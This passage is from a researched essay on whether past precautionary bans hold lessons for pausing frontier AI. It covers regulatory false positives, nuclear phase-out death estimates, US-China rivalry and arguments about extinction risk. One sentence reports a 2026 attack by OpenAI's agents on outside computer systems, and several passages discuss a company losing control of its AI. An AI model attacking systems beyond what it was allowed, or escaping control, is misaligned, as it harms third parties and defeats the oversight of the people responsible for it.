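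| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | 8% | The critic considered one harm and ignored others | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | 7% | Reducing a real risk could raise another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | 5% | The case passed both tests | Saccharin |

The nitrite case closely resembles the invented food preservative example. Nitrites prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, but can form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators considered but rejected a ban in the late 1970s. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture told bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a compound that blocks the harmful reaction. Within two decades the nitrite left in cured meat had fallen by four-fifths, with no loss of protection against botulism.

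Of the four cases that Hansen and Tickner accepted, the swine flu vaccination programme did the most direct harm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the danger was clearer, but the advisory committee never properly discussed his idea. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials stopped the programme because of 107 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Six of those patients had died, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. No epidemic came, and the government spent over $100 million on the programme and about as much again on lawsuits.

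The United States required a warning label on saccharin from 1977 because rats fed it had developed tumours. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill bacteria and insects. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no new uses until the 1980s, by which time the World Health Organization had concluded that irradiated food was safe to eat. Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed much of the American corn crop in 1970. The Department of Agriculture arranged for extra planting in 1971, but the blight did far less damage that year, probably because of the weather.

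Only the saccharin and food irradiation cases involve restrictions on a technology. In the other two, the government expanded an activity as a precaution, and in the swine flu case the precaution injured people.

### How much the 88 cases prove

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the 2007 study labelled many uncertain risks "real". He wrote that the study treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. If he is right, some of the 28 risks it called real should be counted as undecided or even as false positives.

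The undecided cases matter more because there are so many of them. If half of the 32 turned out to be harmless, and governments had restricted all of those, false positives would rise from 4 to 20. Twenty is probably too high, since governments did little about several of them. A 2024 review by Karipidis and colleagues for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. Few governments had restricted phones, so this case would count as an unregulated alarm rather than a false positive. Other undecided cases may prove to be real hazards. Hansen and Tickner list mad cow disease as undecided, but Gee's chapter in the same volume treats it as a known hazard.

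The definition also leaves out some of the mistakes that worry critics most, because a restriction that prevents a real harm but causes a larger one does not count as a false positive. The hypothetical preservative ban would be such a mistake by the first researcher's figures. The National Academies similarly note that sorting chemicals into correct and mistaken classifications assumes that removing a hazard has no large opportunity cost and creates no serious new risk.

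Hansen and Tickner do not measure forgone benefits either, except for rough figures on irradiation. None of their 88 cases is a useful medicine that regulators approved late, so they do not answer the argument about the drug lag. They classify DDT and malaria as a "real risk", but critics of DDT restrictions mainly claim that people died for lack of the insecticide, and evidence that DDT is harmful cannot settle that claim.

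The choice of cases is another difficulty. About half came from two polemics against health scares, a 1998 report by Lieberman and Kwon and a 2001 book by Steven Milloy, whose targets included worries about electric blankets, asbestos in hair dryers and childhood cancer near busy streets. Wildavsky had made the same complaint about five of those cases, and about acid rain and global warming. Hansen and Tickner show convincingly that these writers overstated their argument, but that doesn't establish how often regulators are wrong.

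Comparing the 4 false positives with the late actions in the agency's reports also can't show that late action is more common, because the agency mostly chose hazards already known to be real and the critics chose rules they already disliked. To find an error rate, researchers would have to list every serious warning from some period, then record which hazards were real and which ones governments restricted. The list would include many warnings like the 1998 paper that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism in 12 children. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies found no link.

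In reply, Hansen and Tickner accept that their sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might count differently. They published the criteria and the full list so that others could repeat the work, and they think 88 cases are enough to make the main result secure. They suggest two reasons why they found so few false positives. First, some companies recruit experts to call any rule excessive, which would fill the literature with weak examples. Second, regulators take great care to avoid needless rules, because courts review their decisions, laws may require them to compare costs with benefits, and companies can sue.

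The second reason undermines the 2007 study's conclusion that false positives are not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle in future. If regulators make few such mistakes because they demand strong evidence, they would probably make more if they demanded less. Hansen and Tickner can still argue that needless rules do less damage, since governments can correct them quickly and they may affect fewer people. Their own cases only partly support this. Officials recognized the swine flu mistake within a year, but food irradiation received no new approvals for about 15 years, though this was still much shorter than the delay over asbestos.

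### Predicted and actual costs of regulation

Supporters of earlier action also argue that restrictions usually cost less than opponents predict. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to reduce lead in petrol, it expected the change to use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. The industry put the figure at one million in a newspaper advertisement. After the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals found replacements more cheaply than many had expected.

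Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson tested this claim in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000) by comparing cost forecasts for 28 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them American, with later studies of what the rules had cost. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. But for most kinds of rule, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing one tonne of a pollutant, were too high about as often as they were too low.

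The two results are consistent because many rules achieved less than officials had planned. Suppose a regulator expects factories to remove 100 tonnes of a pollutant at $1,000 a tonne, for a total of $100,000. If the factories remove only 60 tonnes at that price, the total is $60,000. The forecast of the total cost was too high, but only because the factories removed less pollution than expected. Harrington and his colleagues concluded that forecasts of benefits may be too high for the same reason. Costs per unit did fall below the forecasts where rules let companies choose the cheapest method, for example by trading pollution permits, often because of unexpected inventions.

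In 2005 the White House budget office examined 47 rules and found that agencies overestimated benefits more often than costs, but Harrington replied in 2006 that he found no consistent bias in agencies' estimates of the ratio of benefits to costs. All these studies mainly concern what companies spend to comply. The main drawback of an AI pause would be the delay to whatever better models could do, so the record on pollution rules offers little help in predicting it.

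### Waiting for proof of harm from AI

People who hold this view would restrict AI without waiting for proof that it causes serious harm. Gee argues that precaution is most useful when much more is unknown than known, as with emerging technologies. He also distinguishes the strong evidence scientists need to establish a cause from the weaker evidence that can justify a public decision.

Simple arithmetic supports the distinction. Suppose a restriction costs *C* and would fully prevent a harm *H* that would otherwise happen with probability *p*. The restriction is worth its cost if *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. When the harm is 20 times as large as the cost, a probability above 5 percent is enough. An official who insists on 95 percent is acting as though the harm would be barely larger than the cost of preventing it. The calculation still requires an estimate of *p*, and nobody can derive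 one for an AI catastrophe from past cases.

The latency problem also has a counterpart in AI, because in both cases the evidence describes conditions that have already changed. Owners of asbestos factories could say that old evidence exaggerated the present danger, since their factories had become less dusty. AI models become more capable, so a good safety record for today's models may understate the danger from the next ones. At the 1925 conference Emery Hayhurst, a state health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, said that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisoning by leaded petrol, but it could have revealed only the kinds that appear within 27 months. Years of wide AI use without a catastrophe are similarly weak evidence about models that don't exist yet.

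When inspectors and doctors warned about asbestos and leaded petrol, they had already seen people with damaged lungs or lead poisoning, whereas the most serious AI fears are still predictions. These histories therefore support acting on early signs of harm more strongly than they support acting on a prediction alone. The 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems is an early sign of this kind, though it injured nobody. Like Deane's report, the attack is a stronger reason for inspection and controls than for a permanent ban.

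A government that restricted any product after one alarming report would also have withdrawn the MMR vaccine. Research made the difference in that case, because independent scientists published large studies of the vaccine within a few years of the first warning. The US government, by contrast, left research on leaded petrol to its makers for four decades. More recently, according to Gee, the EU spent only about 3 percent of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their possible hazards.

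## The views that only some precedents apply to AI, or that none do

Some writers doubt that past bans hold lessons for AI, though people who think those bans did more harm than good and people who think governments act too late both assume that they do. Some of the doubters would learn only from cases that resemble AI in the ways that matter. Some think that insecticides and food additives are almost irrelevant to a technology that might kill everyone. Others think AI will be harder to restrain than anything before it, however strong the reasons for restraint.

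### Technologies that nobody built

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists about twenty technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built, many of which had seemed inevitable. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never carried out. The reasons vary widely. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas thinks that fear of the risks, treaty commitments, public pressure or a country's reputation was decisive in only a few cases.

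Maas argues that people underestimate how often states hold back from building a technology. People remember the weapons that states built, but they hear little about cancelled projects and assume those would never have worked. However, Maas doesn't count the technologies that states built despite serious doubts, so his list is evidence that restraint is possible, but not of how common it is.

The more useful part of Maas's essay describes the conditions that made it easier for a country to hold back alone. Some projects would have taken years and earned nothing along the way, some belonged to a single institution, and some were unpopular. Maas thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI. Each new model earns money that helps pay for the next, and no single committee could cancel the field the way a Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. Public dislike of AI has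 grown since he wrote, though. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed some 75 projects in the first quarter of 2026. Many opponents worry about electricity bills, so cheaper power might change their minds.

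### Valuable technologies that people turned down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that societies often slow down valuable technologies out of caution. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Countries have barely pursued genetic changes to human embryos, although no international agreement forced them to hold back, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried it. She also notes that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug, penicillin, until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people think.

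Penicillin is weak support for that conclusion, because in 1928 nobody knew how much it would be worth, whereas investors believe they know how much AI will be worth. According to García Herrero, the largest cloud companies issued more than $350 billion in bonds between January and late September 2026.

Grace's research group, AI Impacts, has looked for closer parallels in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases in which someone could have expected a large gain from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet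 for decades an informal norm, with no law behind it, kept climate scientists from studying it much. But the norm was fragile. After one prominent climate scientist, Paul Crutzen, broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Korzekwa's main doubt about his own cases is that it is unclear who would have profited. Everyone would enjoy a cooler climate whether or not they paid for it, so no company had much reason to defy the scientists. AI companies have more reason to do so because they charge their users. He also doubts that a taboo would work in a field where so many people have already built careers.

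### When a mistake would be final

A government can lift a mistaken ban on a food additive, or ban leaded petrol after mistakenly permitting it. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake or assess it afterwards. Some people conclude that the record of ordinary bans is nearly irrelevant, since it cannot include the outcome they most want to avoid. The same reasoning weakens the common reply that predictions of human extinction have always been wrong, because anyone alive to check the record would find that they had been.

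The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Futures Project both base their proposals on stakes of this size. So does the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop. He compared the race to build more capable AI to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first plan to slowing to about 50. After Amodei's November essay, he revised that to 85. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI. Waiting 14 days after each generation would delay that loss by 84 days.

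The same calculation gives a better result for the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 360 to 540 days, close to the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waits unless his competitors do. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay doing so.

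His argument doesn't mention or need past bans, but it does need the risk to be substantial, because otherwise anyone could set aside the historical record by claiming that a technology might end the world. Scientists have investigated such claims before. During the Manhattan Project, physicists calculated that a nuclear explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, others pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions than the collider would for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Nobody has a comparable calculation or natural experiment for AI, which makes its risk harder to dismiss but also harder to estimate.

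### Profit, copying and rivalry with China

A third group of writers thinks that restraint would fail even if it were desirable. They point to the profits and to how easily software can be copied. A government can close a reactor, but anyone can keep a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) once a company has published them. Easy copying is a serious objection to banning the use of existing models, but a weaker one to pausing frontier training, which needs large numbers of advanced chips. Stolen or published models could still help a rival catch up.

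The other obstacle is China. President Trump called efforts to make his administration slow AI development part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Amodei doesn't want the United States to pause alone either. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that on 6 December he called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low", but added "we should try".

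Many Chinese commentators saw September's calls for pacing as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei gave them some reason to in his essay, where he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a milder version of the complaint from Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power. Chinese experts thought that Americans on both sides of the argument wanted to contain China (interviewed in Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’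 is not real conflict*).

Few of these critics denied that AI is dangerous. One expert said that no winner of the AI race could escape the risks (quoted in Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but neither agreement limits training.

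Some Chinese researchers describe the same pressure to race as their American counterparts. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Liu expects AI to match him soon at the specialised programming he loves, but thinks that if he slowed down, other companies would build the same models anyway. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* gave a similar reason for wanting governments to act. But Liu also distrusts Anthropic so much that he compared the prospect of it controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first, a comparison Zhang calls abhorrent. An agreement would relieve the pressure only if each side believed the other would keep to it.

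### How AI differs from the precedents

Differences between AI and earlier technologies can affect the reasons for a restriction, the chance that it would hold, or both.

| Feature | Frontier AI compared with most precedents | Case for restricting it | Chance that a restriction holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Nobody can recall a model once copies have spread, whereas regulators could take DDT off the market | Stronger | Lower once copies are out |
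| Size of the worst case | Possibly extinction, and a single system might be enough | Stronger | Lower, since one violation could be disastrous |
| Concentration of supply | A few companies make the most advanced chips, and a few train frontier models | Little effect | Higher |
| Speed of change | Models improve within months, whereas asbestos took decades to reveal its harm | Stronger, though each month of delay may cost more | Lower, since rules soon go out of date |
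| Military value | High, as with nuclear technology but unlike modified crops or supersonic airliners | Weaker for a country acting alone | Lower |
| Visibility of violations | Training looks much like other computing, whereas a reactor is hard to hide | Little effect | Lower |

The size of the worst case also affects how strong enforcement needs to be. Korzekwa points out that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a rule that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. He worries that equally strong enforcement would not be adequate for AI if one system could endanger the whole world. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous each system is. Suppose that companies would otherwise train 100 dangerous models, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A rule that stops 95 of them reduces the total chance of catastrophe from about 63 percent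 to about 5 percent. But if each model has a 50 percent chance, the total is still about 97 percent with only the remaining five. Imperfect enforcement therefore reduces the risk much more if each model is slightly dangerous than if almost any of them would be fatal.

Korzekwa notes that an inspector may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a model from one that is updating a search engine. But advanced chips are physical objects with few makers, so governments could track them more easily than code. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) includes several proposals that would treat chips somewhat as nuclear treaties treat uranium. The comparison has limits, since chips aren't radioactive and are harder to detect.

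### How researchers use the nuclear comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter strategically and could do harm on a global scale. They also recognise that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its dangers.

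Hatz found that many of the works don't depend on a close resemblance between AI and the earlier technology. Some borrow concepts, as in a proposal that adapts nuclear deterrence to a world in which rival states could sabotage each other's AI projects, so that none dares to seek sole control of superintelligence. Others identify mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that AI companies shouldn't postpone safety work until the last moment in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. Others use history to argue that radical ideas deserve consideration. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Diplomats seriously discussed it, so a similar proposal for AI is at least not absurd.

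But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, and one study in the review concludes that it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China has objected to Amodei's essay on much the same grounds. The study contrasts the plan with the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. If that explanation is right, an AI agreement that leaves China permanently behind is unlikely to succeed, however great the danger.

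Hatz concludes that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful despite the differences. But she included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her sample leaves out researchers who considered the comparison and abandoned it. Her review is good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence that the lessons they draw are correct. Some of the researchers she cites similarly point out that nuclear weapons are a single case, and that nobody can rerun the 1940s to see whether another policy would have worked.

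### Evidence that applies even if the stakes differ

The argument from extinction makes some of the record irrelevant. The four false positives among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases are no guide to how likely an AI catastrophe is, and the death toll from a past ban doesn't determine whether to accept that risk. But whether a pause works also depends on how companies, officials and rival governments behave, and past bans provide some evidence about that.

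Häggström calculates that six 14-day waits would gain 84 days. He assumes, generously to Amodei, that no progress happens during each wait and that the company doesn't store up advances to use afterwards. If researchers spent the waits preparing faster training methods, the gain would be smaller. Evidence about what scientists did during earlier moratoria, including the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA, therefore bears directly on his figure.

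Leakage matters even more to a company that stops alone. Häggström's metaphor has one car, but several companies are developing frontier AI, and each could endanger all of humanity. One company's stop reduces the danger only if the others slow down or if it delays whichever company would have reached dangerous AI first. History offers some hope that others might follow. In 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and three years later both countries signed a treaty banning them. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. The AI Futures Project, despite its view of the stakes, would not keep the United States paused while China raced ahead.

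Evidence about how long past restrictions lasted also applies to AI, although people will judge it differently. If temporary restrictions tend to outlast their purpose, Amodei has a reason to want a firm end date, because he expects AI to cure diseases. Someone who expects the next few generations of models to kill everyone would welcome the longer restrictions.

None of these figures applies exactly to AI. Governments that feared extinction would probably inspect data centres more strictly than Britain inspected asbestos factories. But a company or country that broke an AI pause might gain far more than a factory owner who ignored the dust rules. Past rates of leakage and enforcement are best treated as starting estimates, then adjusted for how many governments fear extinction and how much a violator could gain.

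## Deaths attributed to the retreat from nuclear power

Economists have estimated the loss of life that resulted when governments closed nuclear reactors, or companies stopped building them, after the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. In Germany, power companies burned more coal, and the added air pollution is estimated to have killed about 1,100 people a year. In Japan, people used less electricity after the reactors stopped and suffered more from cold and heat. The worldwide estimate of 318 million lost years of life is much harder to test because it concerns reactors that nobody built.

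### Japan: expensive electricity and cold homes

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off the cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and several reactor cores melted. Within 14 months every reactor in Japan had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied about 30 percent of the country's electricity, and imported coal, gas and oil replaced most of it. These fuels cost more, so the power companies asked the government to let them raise household prices.

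Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, followed the consequences through monthly records from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Each region of Japan had a single power company, and some had relied on reactors far more than others. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but by only 15 percent in Chugoku, which had used almost no nuclear power. The economists could therefore compare cities whose prices rose by different amounts for reasons unrelated to their residents' health. They estimated three relationships:

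1. **Price and use.** When the price rose by 10 percent, households used about 3 percent less electricity two months later, once the higher bills had arrived.
2. **Cold and death.** Each extra hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028 percent, compared with an hour at 15–19°C. A whole day below freezing raised it by about 0.7 percent.
3. **Price and cold together.** A 10 percent price rise added about 0.01 percentage points to the effect of each freezing hour, making it about a third larger.

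From these, Neidell and colleagues calculated that cold weather killed 1,683 people a year in the 21 cities, and that 320 of them would have lived if prices had not risen. That makes 1,280 deaths over four years. The 21 cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so dividing by 0.28 gave the researchers a national total of over 4,500.

This scaling is the weakest step. It treats the rest of Japan as having the same weather, the same response to prices and the same vulnerability to cold as the big cities. Freezing hours are very unevenly spread. Sapporo, on the northern island of Hokkaido, has about 2,000 a year, while the sample's cities around Tokyo average 43. Sapporo has about a twentieth of the sample's residents but accounts for roughly three-fifths of the freezing hours they live through. Many people in the region also heat with kerosene or gas, so electricity prices should matter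 less there. When the economists left Hokkaido out, the effect of each freezing hour remained, but the other cities have few such hours. The national total could be too high, but it could also be too low, because much of rural Japan is colder than its cities.

The estimate of 1,280 deaths is also uncertain. If the margin of error on the study's main result carries over to the death count, the true number could be between about 400 and about 2,200. The economists also counted only hours below freezing. For hours between 0 and 4°C, which are five times as common, they found slightly fewer deaths where prices were higher. They had reason to leave that result out, because it is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Still, it would be odd for high prices to kill people at −1°C but not at 1°C.

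### Fukushima's own death toll

Neidell and colleagues compare their total with a projection that radiation from Fukushima will eventually kill 130 people. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the first version of their study, they concluded that ending nuclear production had "contributed to more deaths than the accident itself". They later changed the title and removed this sentence from the abstract, but kept the comparison in the text.

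The figure of 130 radiation deaths leaves out most of the people who died because of the accident. Neidell and colleagues cite a newspaper count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation by March 2015. Many of these people were old or ill and did not survive the move or the months in temporary housing. Radiation and evacuation together account for 1,362 deaths, slightly more than the 1,280 attributed to high prices in the 21 cities. The claim that high prices killed more people than the accident therefore depends on the scaled-up national figure.

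The evacuation deaths count as harm from nuclear power when deciding whether to run the other reactors, because another meltdown would probably lead to another evacuation. They count as harm from caution when judging whether officials moved too many people, because the evacuation was itself a precaution. The projection of 130 can't show whether officials moved too many, because it is for a population that had mostly left the worst areas.

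The deaths attributed to closing the other reactors should be compared with the benefit of the closures, which was a lower risk of another accident. Neidell and colleagues did not estimate that reduction in risk. The death toll of the first accident is the wrong comparison because the closures could not undo that accident.

### Japan's energy-saving campaigns

He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, reached a much larger estimate for the same country. They studied government campaigns that asked people to use less electricity so that the grid would not fail. Regional reduction targets went as high as 15 percent, and officials advised households to use fans instead of air conditioners, or to set air conditioners to 28°C. He and Tanaka compared areas with high and low targets from 2008 to 2015, excluding the three prefectures that the tsunami damaged most. They estimate that the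 campaigns caused about 7,710 premature deaths a year, almost all among people over 65.

eceee's *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies* reports that about 60 percent of these deaths came in summer. With an average target in force, a day with an average temperature above 30°C caused 0.245 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 0.093 without one. Heatstroke cases needing an ambulance also rose more on hot days in areas with higher targets, which makes the explanation more convincing.

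At 7,710 deaths a year, the toll over four years would be about 31,000, nearly seven times the national figure from Neidell and colleagues. The estimates differ because Neidell and colleagues looked only at prices, while He and Tanaka found that prices explain just 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use. Public appeals and fear of blackouts accounted for most of the rest, especially in summer. Adding the two totals would probably count some deaths twice, because prices often rose most where electricity-saving targets were highest.

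It is also unclear how many of the 7,710 deaths should be attributed to the reactor closures. The closures made electricity scarce, but the government chose how to ration it. It exempted hospitals from many of the measures and could have told elderly people to keep their air conditioning on. Japan would have had some shortage in 2011 even if every undamaged reactor had kept running, because the earthquake and tsunami also knocked out other power stations.

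### Germany: coal in place of reactors

After Fukushima, Germany took eight older reactors offline for testing and never restarted them, and it had closed two more by the end of 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what would have happened if all ten had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of electricity demand, fuel prices, weather and the output of individual power plants, then used it to predict how much each plant would have generated with the reactors open and with them closed.

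The closures cut nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year, or 38 percent. Plants burning hard coal produced an extra 28.5 terawatt-hours and gas plants 8.3, and Germany bought about 10 more from its neighbours. The economists calculated the extra pollution from each plant and multiplied it by published estimates of the harm that pollution does. This gave an estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year and a net cost of $12.2 billion, including $8.7 billion for the deaths.

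The harm estimates came from a report by Europe Beyond Coal, a campaign that wants coal plants closed. As a check, Jarvis and colleagues used readings from pollution monitors near the plants and estimated about half as much harm. That calculation probably misses some deaths, because it covers only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, about 7.5 percent of Germans.

| Version or assumption | Extra deaths a year | Net cost a year |
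|---|---|---|
| Working paper, main estimate | 1,100 | $12.2 billion |
| Harm estimated from pollution monitors | About 540 | About $7.8 billion |
| Each life valued at $3 million instead of $7.9 million | 1,100 | $6.4 billion |
| Phase-out also speeds up renewable power | About 960 | $10.4 billion |
| Published article (2022) | No count in the abstract | €3–8 billion |

The published article, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), gives a range of costs whose top is well below the working paper's estimate of $12.2 billion (about €11 billion). Deaths from air pollution are still the largest part of the cost, but the widely quoted figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the older, higher estimate.

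Unlike Neidell and colleagues, Jarvis and colleagues compare the German closures with the accidents they might have prevented. They assume that the reactors would otherwise have run for up to 21 more years, which puts the total cost of closing them at about $250 billion. An accident like Fukushima might cost $750 billion, so the closures would pay for themselves only if the chance of such an accident in Germany over those 21 years was at least about one in three. At the published article's lower figure of €3 billion a year, the chance would still have to be about one in ten.

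The real chance of such an accident in Germany was probably far smaller. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the world has a 50 percent chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so a proportional share of that risk gives it a chance of between 0.4 and 1 percent over 21 years.

The same rate can be used to make the comparison missing from the Japanese study. Japan had about one in eight of the world's reactors, so the chance of a second Fukushima there between 2011 and 2014 was roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percent. If a second accident would have killed as many people as the first, the expected toll was under ten deaths. Even if earthquakes make Japanese reactors ten times as dangerous as the average, the expected toll stays below 100, compared with 1,280 deaths in the cities alone. This is a strong argument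 against keeping the reactors closed for four years, but a weaker one against closing them for a few months, when regulators had just learned that their assumptions about tsunamis were wrong and needed time to check the other plants.

The number of German deaths attributable to the 2011 decision depends on what would have happened otherwise. Around 2000, an earlier government had agreed to close every reactor by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives into the 2030s, then returned to a version of the old plan after Fukushima. Under the original agreement, several of the eight reactors would have closed within a few years anyway. Deaths caused by their absence after that point would still result from Germany's caution about nuclear power, but not from its reaction to Fukushima.

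Germany could also have closed the reactors and still avoided many of the deaths by closing or cleaning up coal plants first. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) projected that pollution from German coal plants would kill 26,000 people between 2022 and 2038. CREA's *Health Impacts of Germany’s Proposed Coal Power Plant Emissions Limits* estimates that using the best available pollution controls on plants that run beyond 2030 would reduce that to 9,200.

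### The world: 318 million years of life

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimated the loss from reactors that countries never built. The number of working reactors rose quickly until 1985 and very slowly after Chernobyl. After the accident, the average country in their data added 0.301 fewer reactors a year than before. Across all 34 countries over 38 years, that comes to 389 missing reactors (0.301 × 34 × 38).

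The estimate of a nuclear plant's health benefit uses satellite measurements of airborne particles from 2001 to 2020. After a plant opened, particle levels in the nearest city fell by more than 15 percent. An index from the University of Chicago converts this drop into gains in life expectancy. Multiplying those gains by the number of people living nearby gives 816,058 life years per plant, or about 318 million for 389 plants.

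The economists describe their calculation as preliminary and write that the estimate "should not be interpreted literally", but it spread anyway. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, drew attention to the paper within weeks, and the 318 million figure also appears in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*.

The arithmetic has at least two problems. First, 389 is the number of missing reactors, but 816,058 is the benefit per plant, and many plants have several reactors. If the missing reactors had been built in pairs, the total would be 159 million. Second, the Chicago index gives the gain for people who breathe cleaner air permanently, but reactors added steadily over 38 years would have run for an average of only 19 years by the end of the period.

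The German study provides a rough check. Its 1,100 deaths a year come to about 130 for each closed reactor. The 389 missing reactors would have run for 19 years on average, or about 7,400 reactor-years in total. At the German rate, their absence would have caused about 960,000 deaths. If each death took ten years of life, the loss would be just under ten million life years, about 3 percent of 318 million. Coal plants were dirtier in the 1980s and 1990s, so the German rate is probably too low for those decades, but it would have to be over 30 times as high for the loss to reach 318 million.

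Makarin and colleagues did not put a value on the meltdowns that the missing reactors might have caused, because meltdowns are too rare for them to estimate the damage well. This omission affects the death count less than the errors above do. The world has had three serious meltdown accidents in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so another 7,400 might have caused one more. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* puts Chernobyl's eventual toll at tens of thousands of cancer cases across Europe over 80 years, most of them undetectable among ordinary cancers. Even the number of cases is far below 960,000 deaths. A death count leaves out the land that a meltdown makes uninhabitable and the financial cost, which can reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

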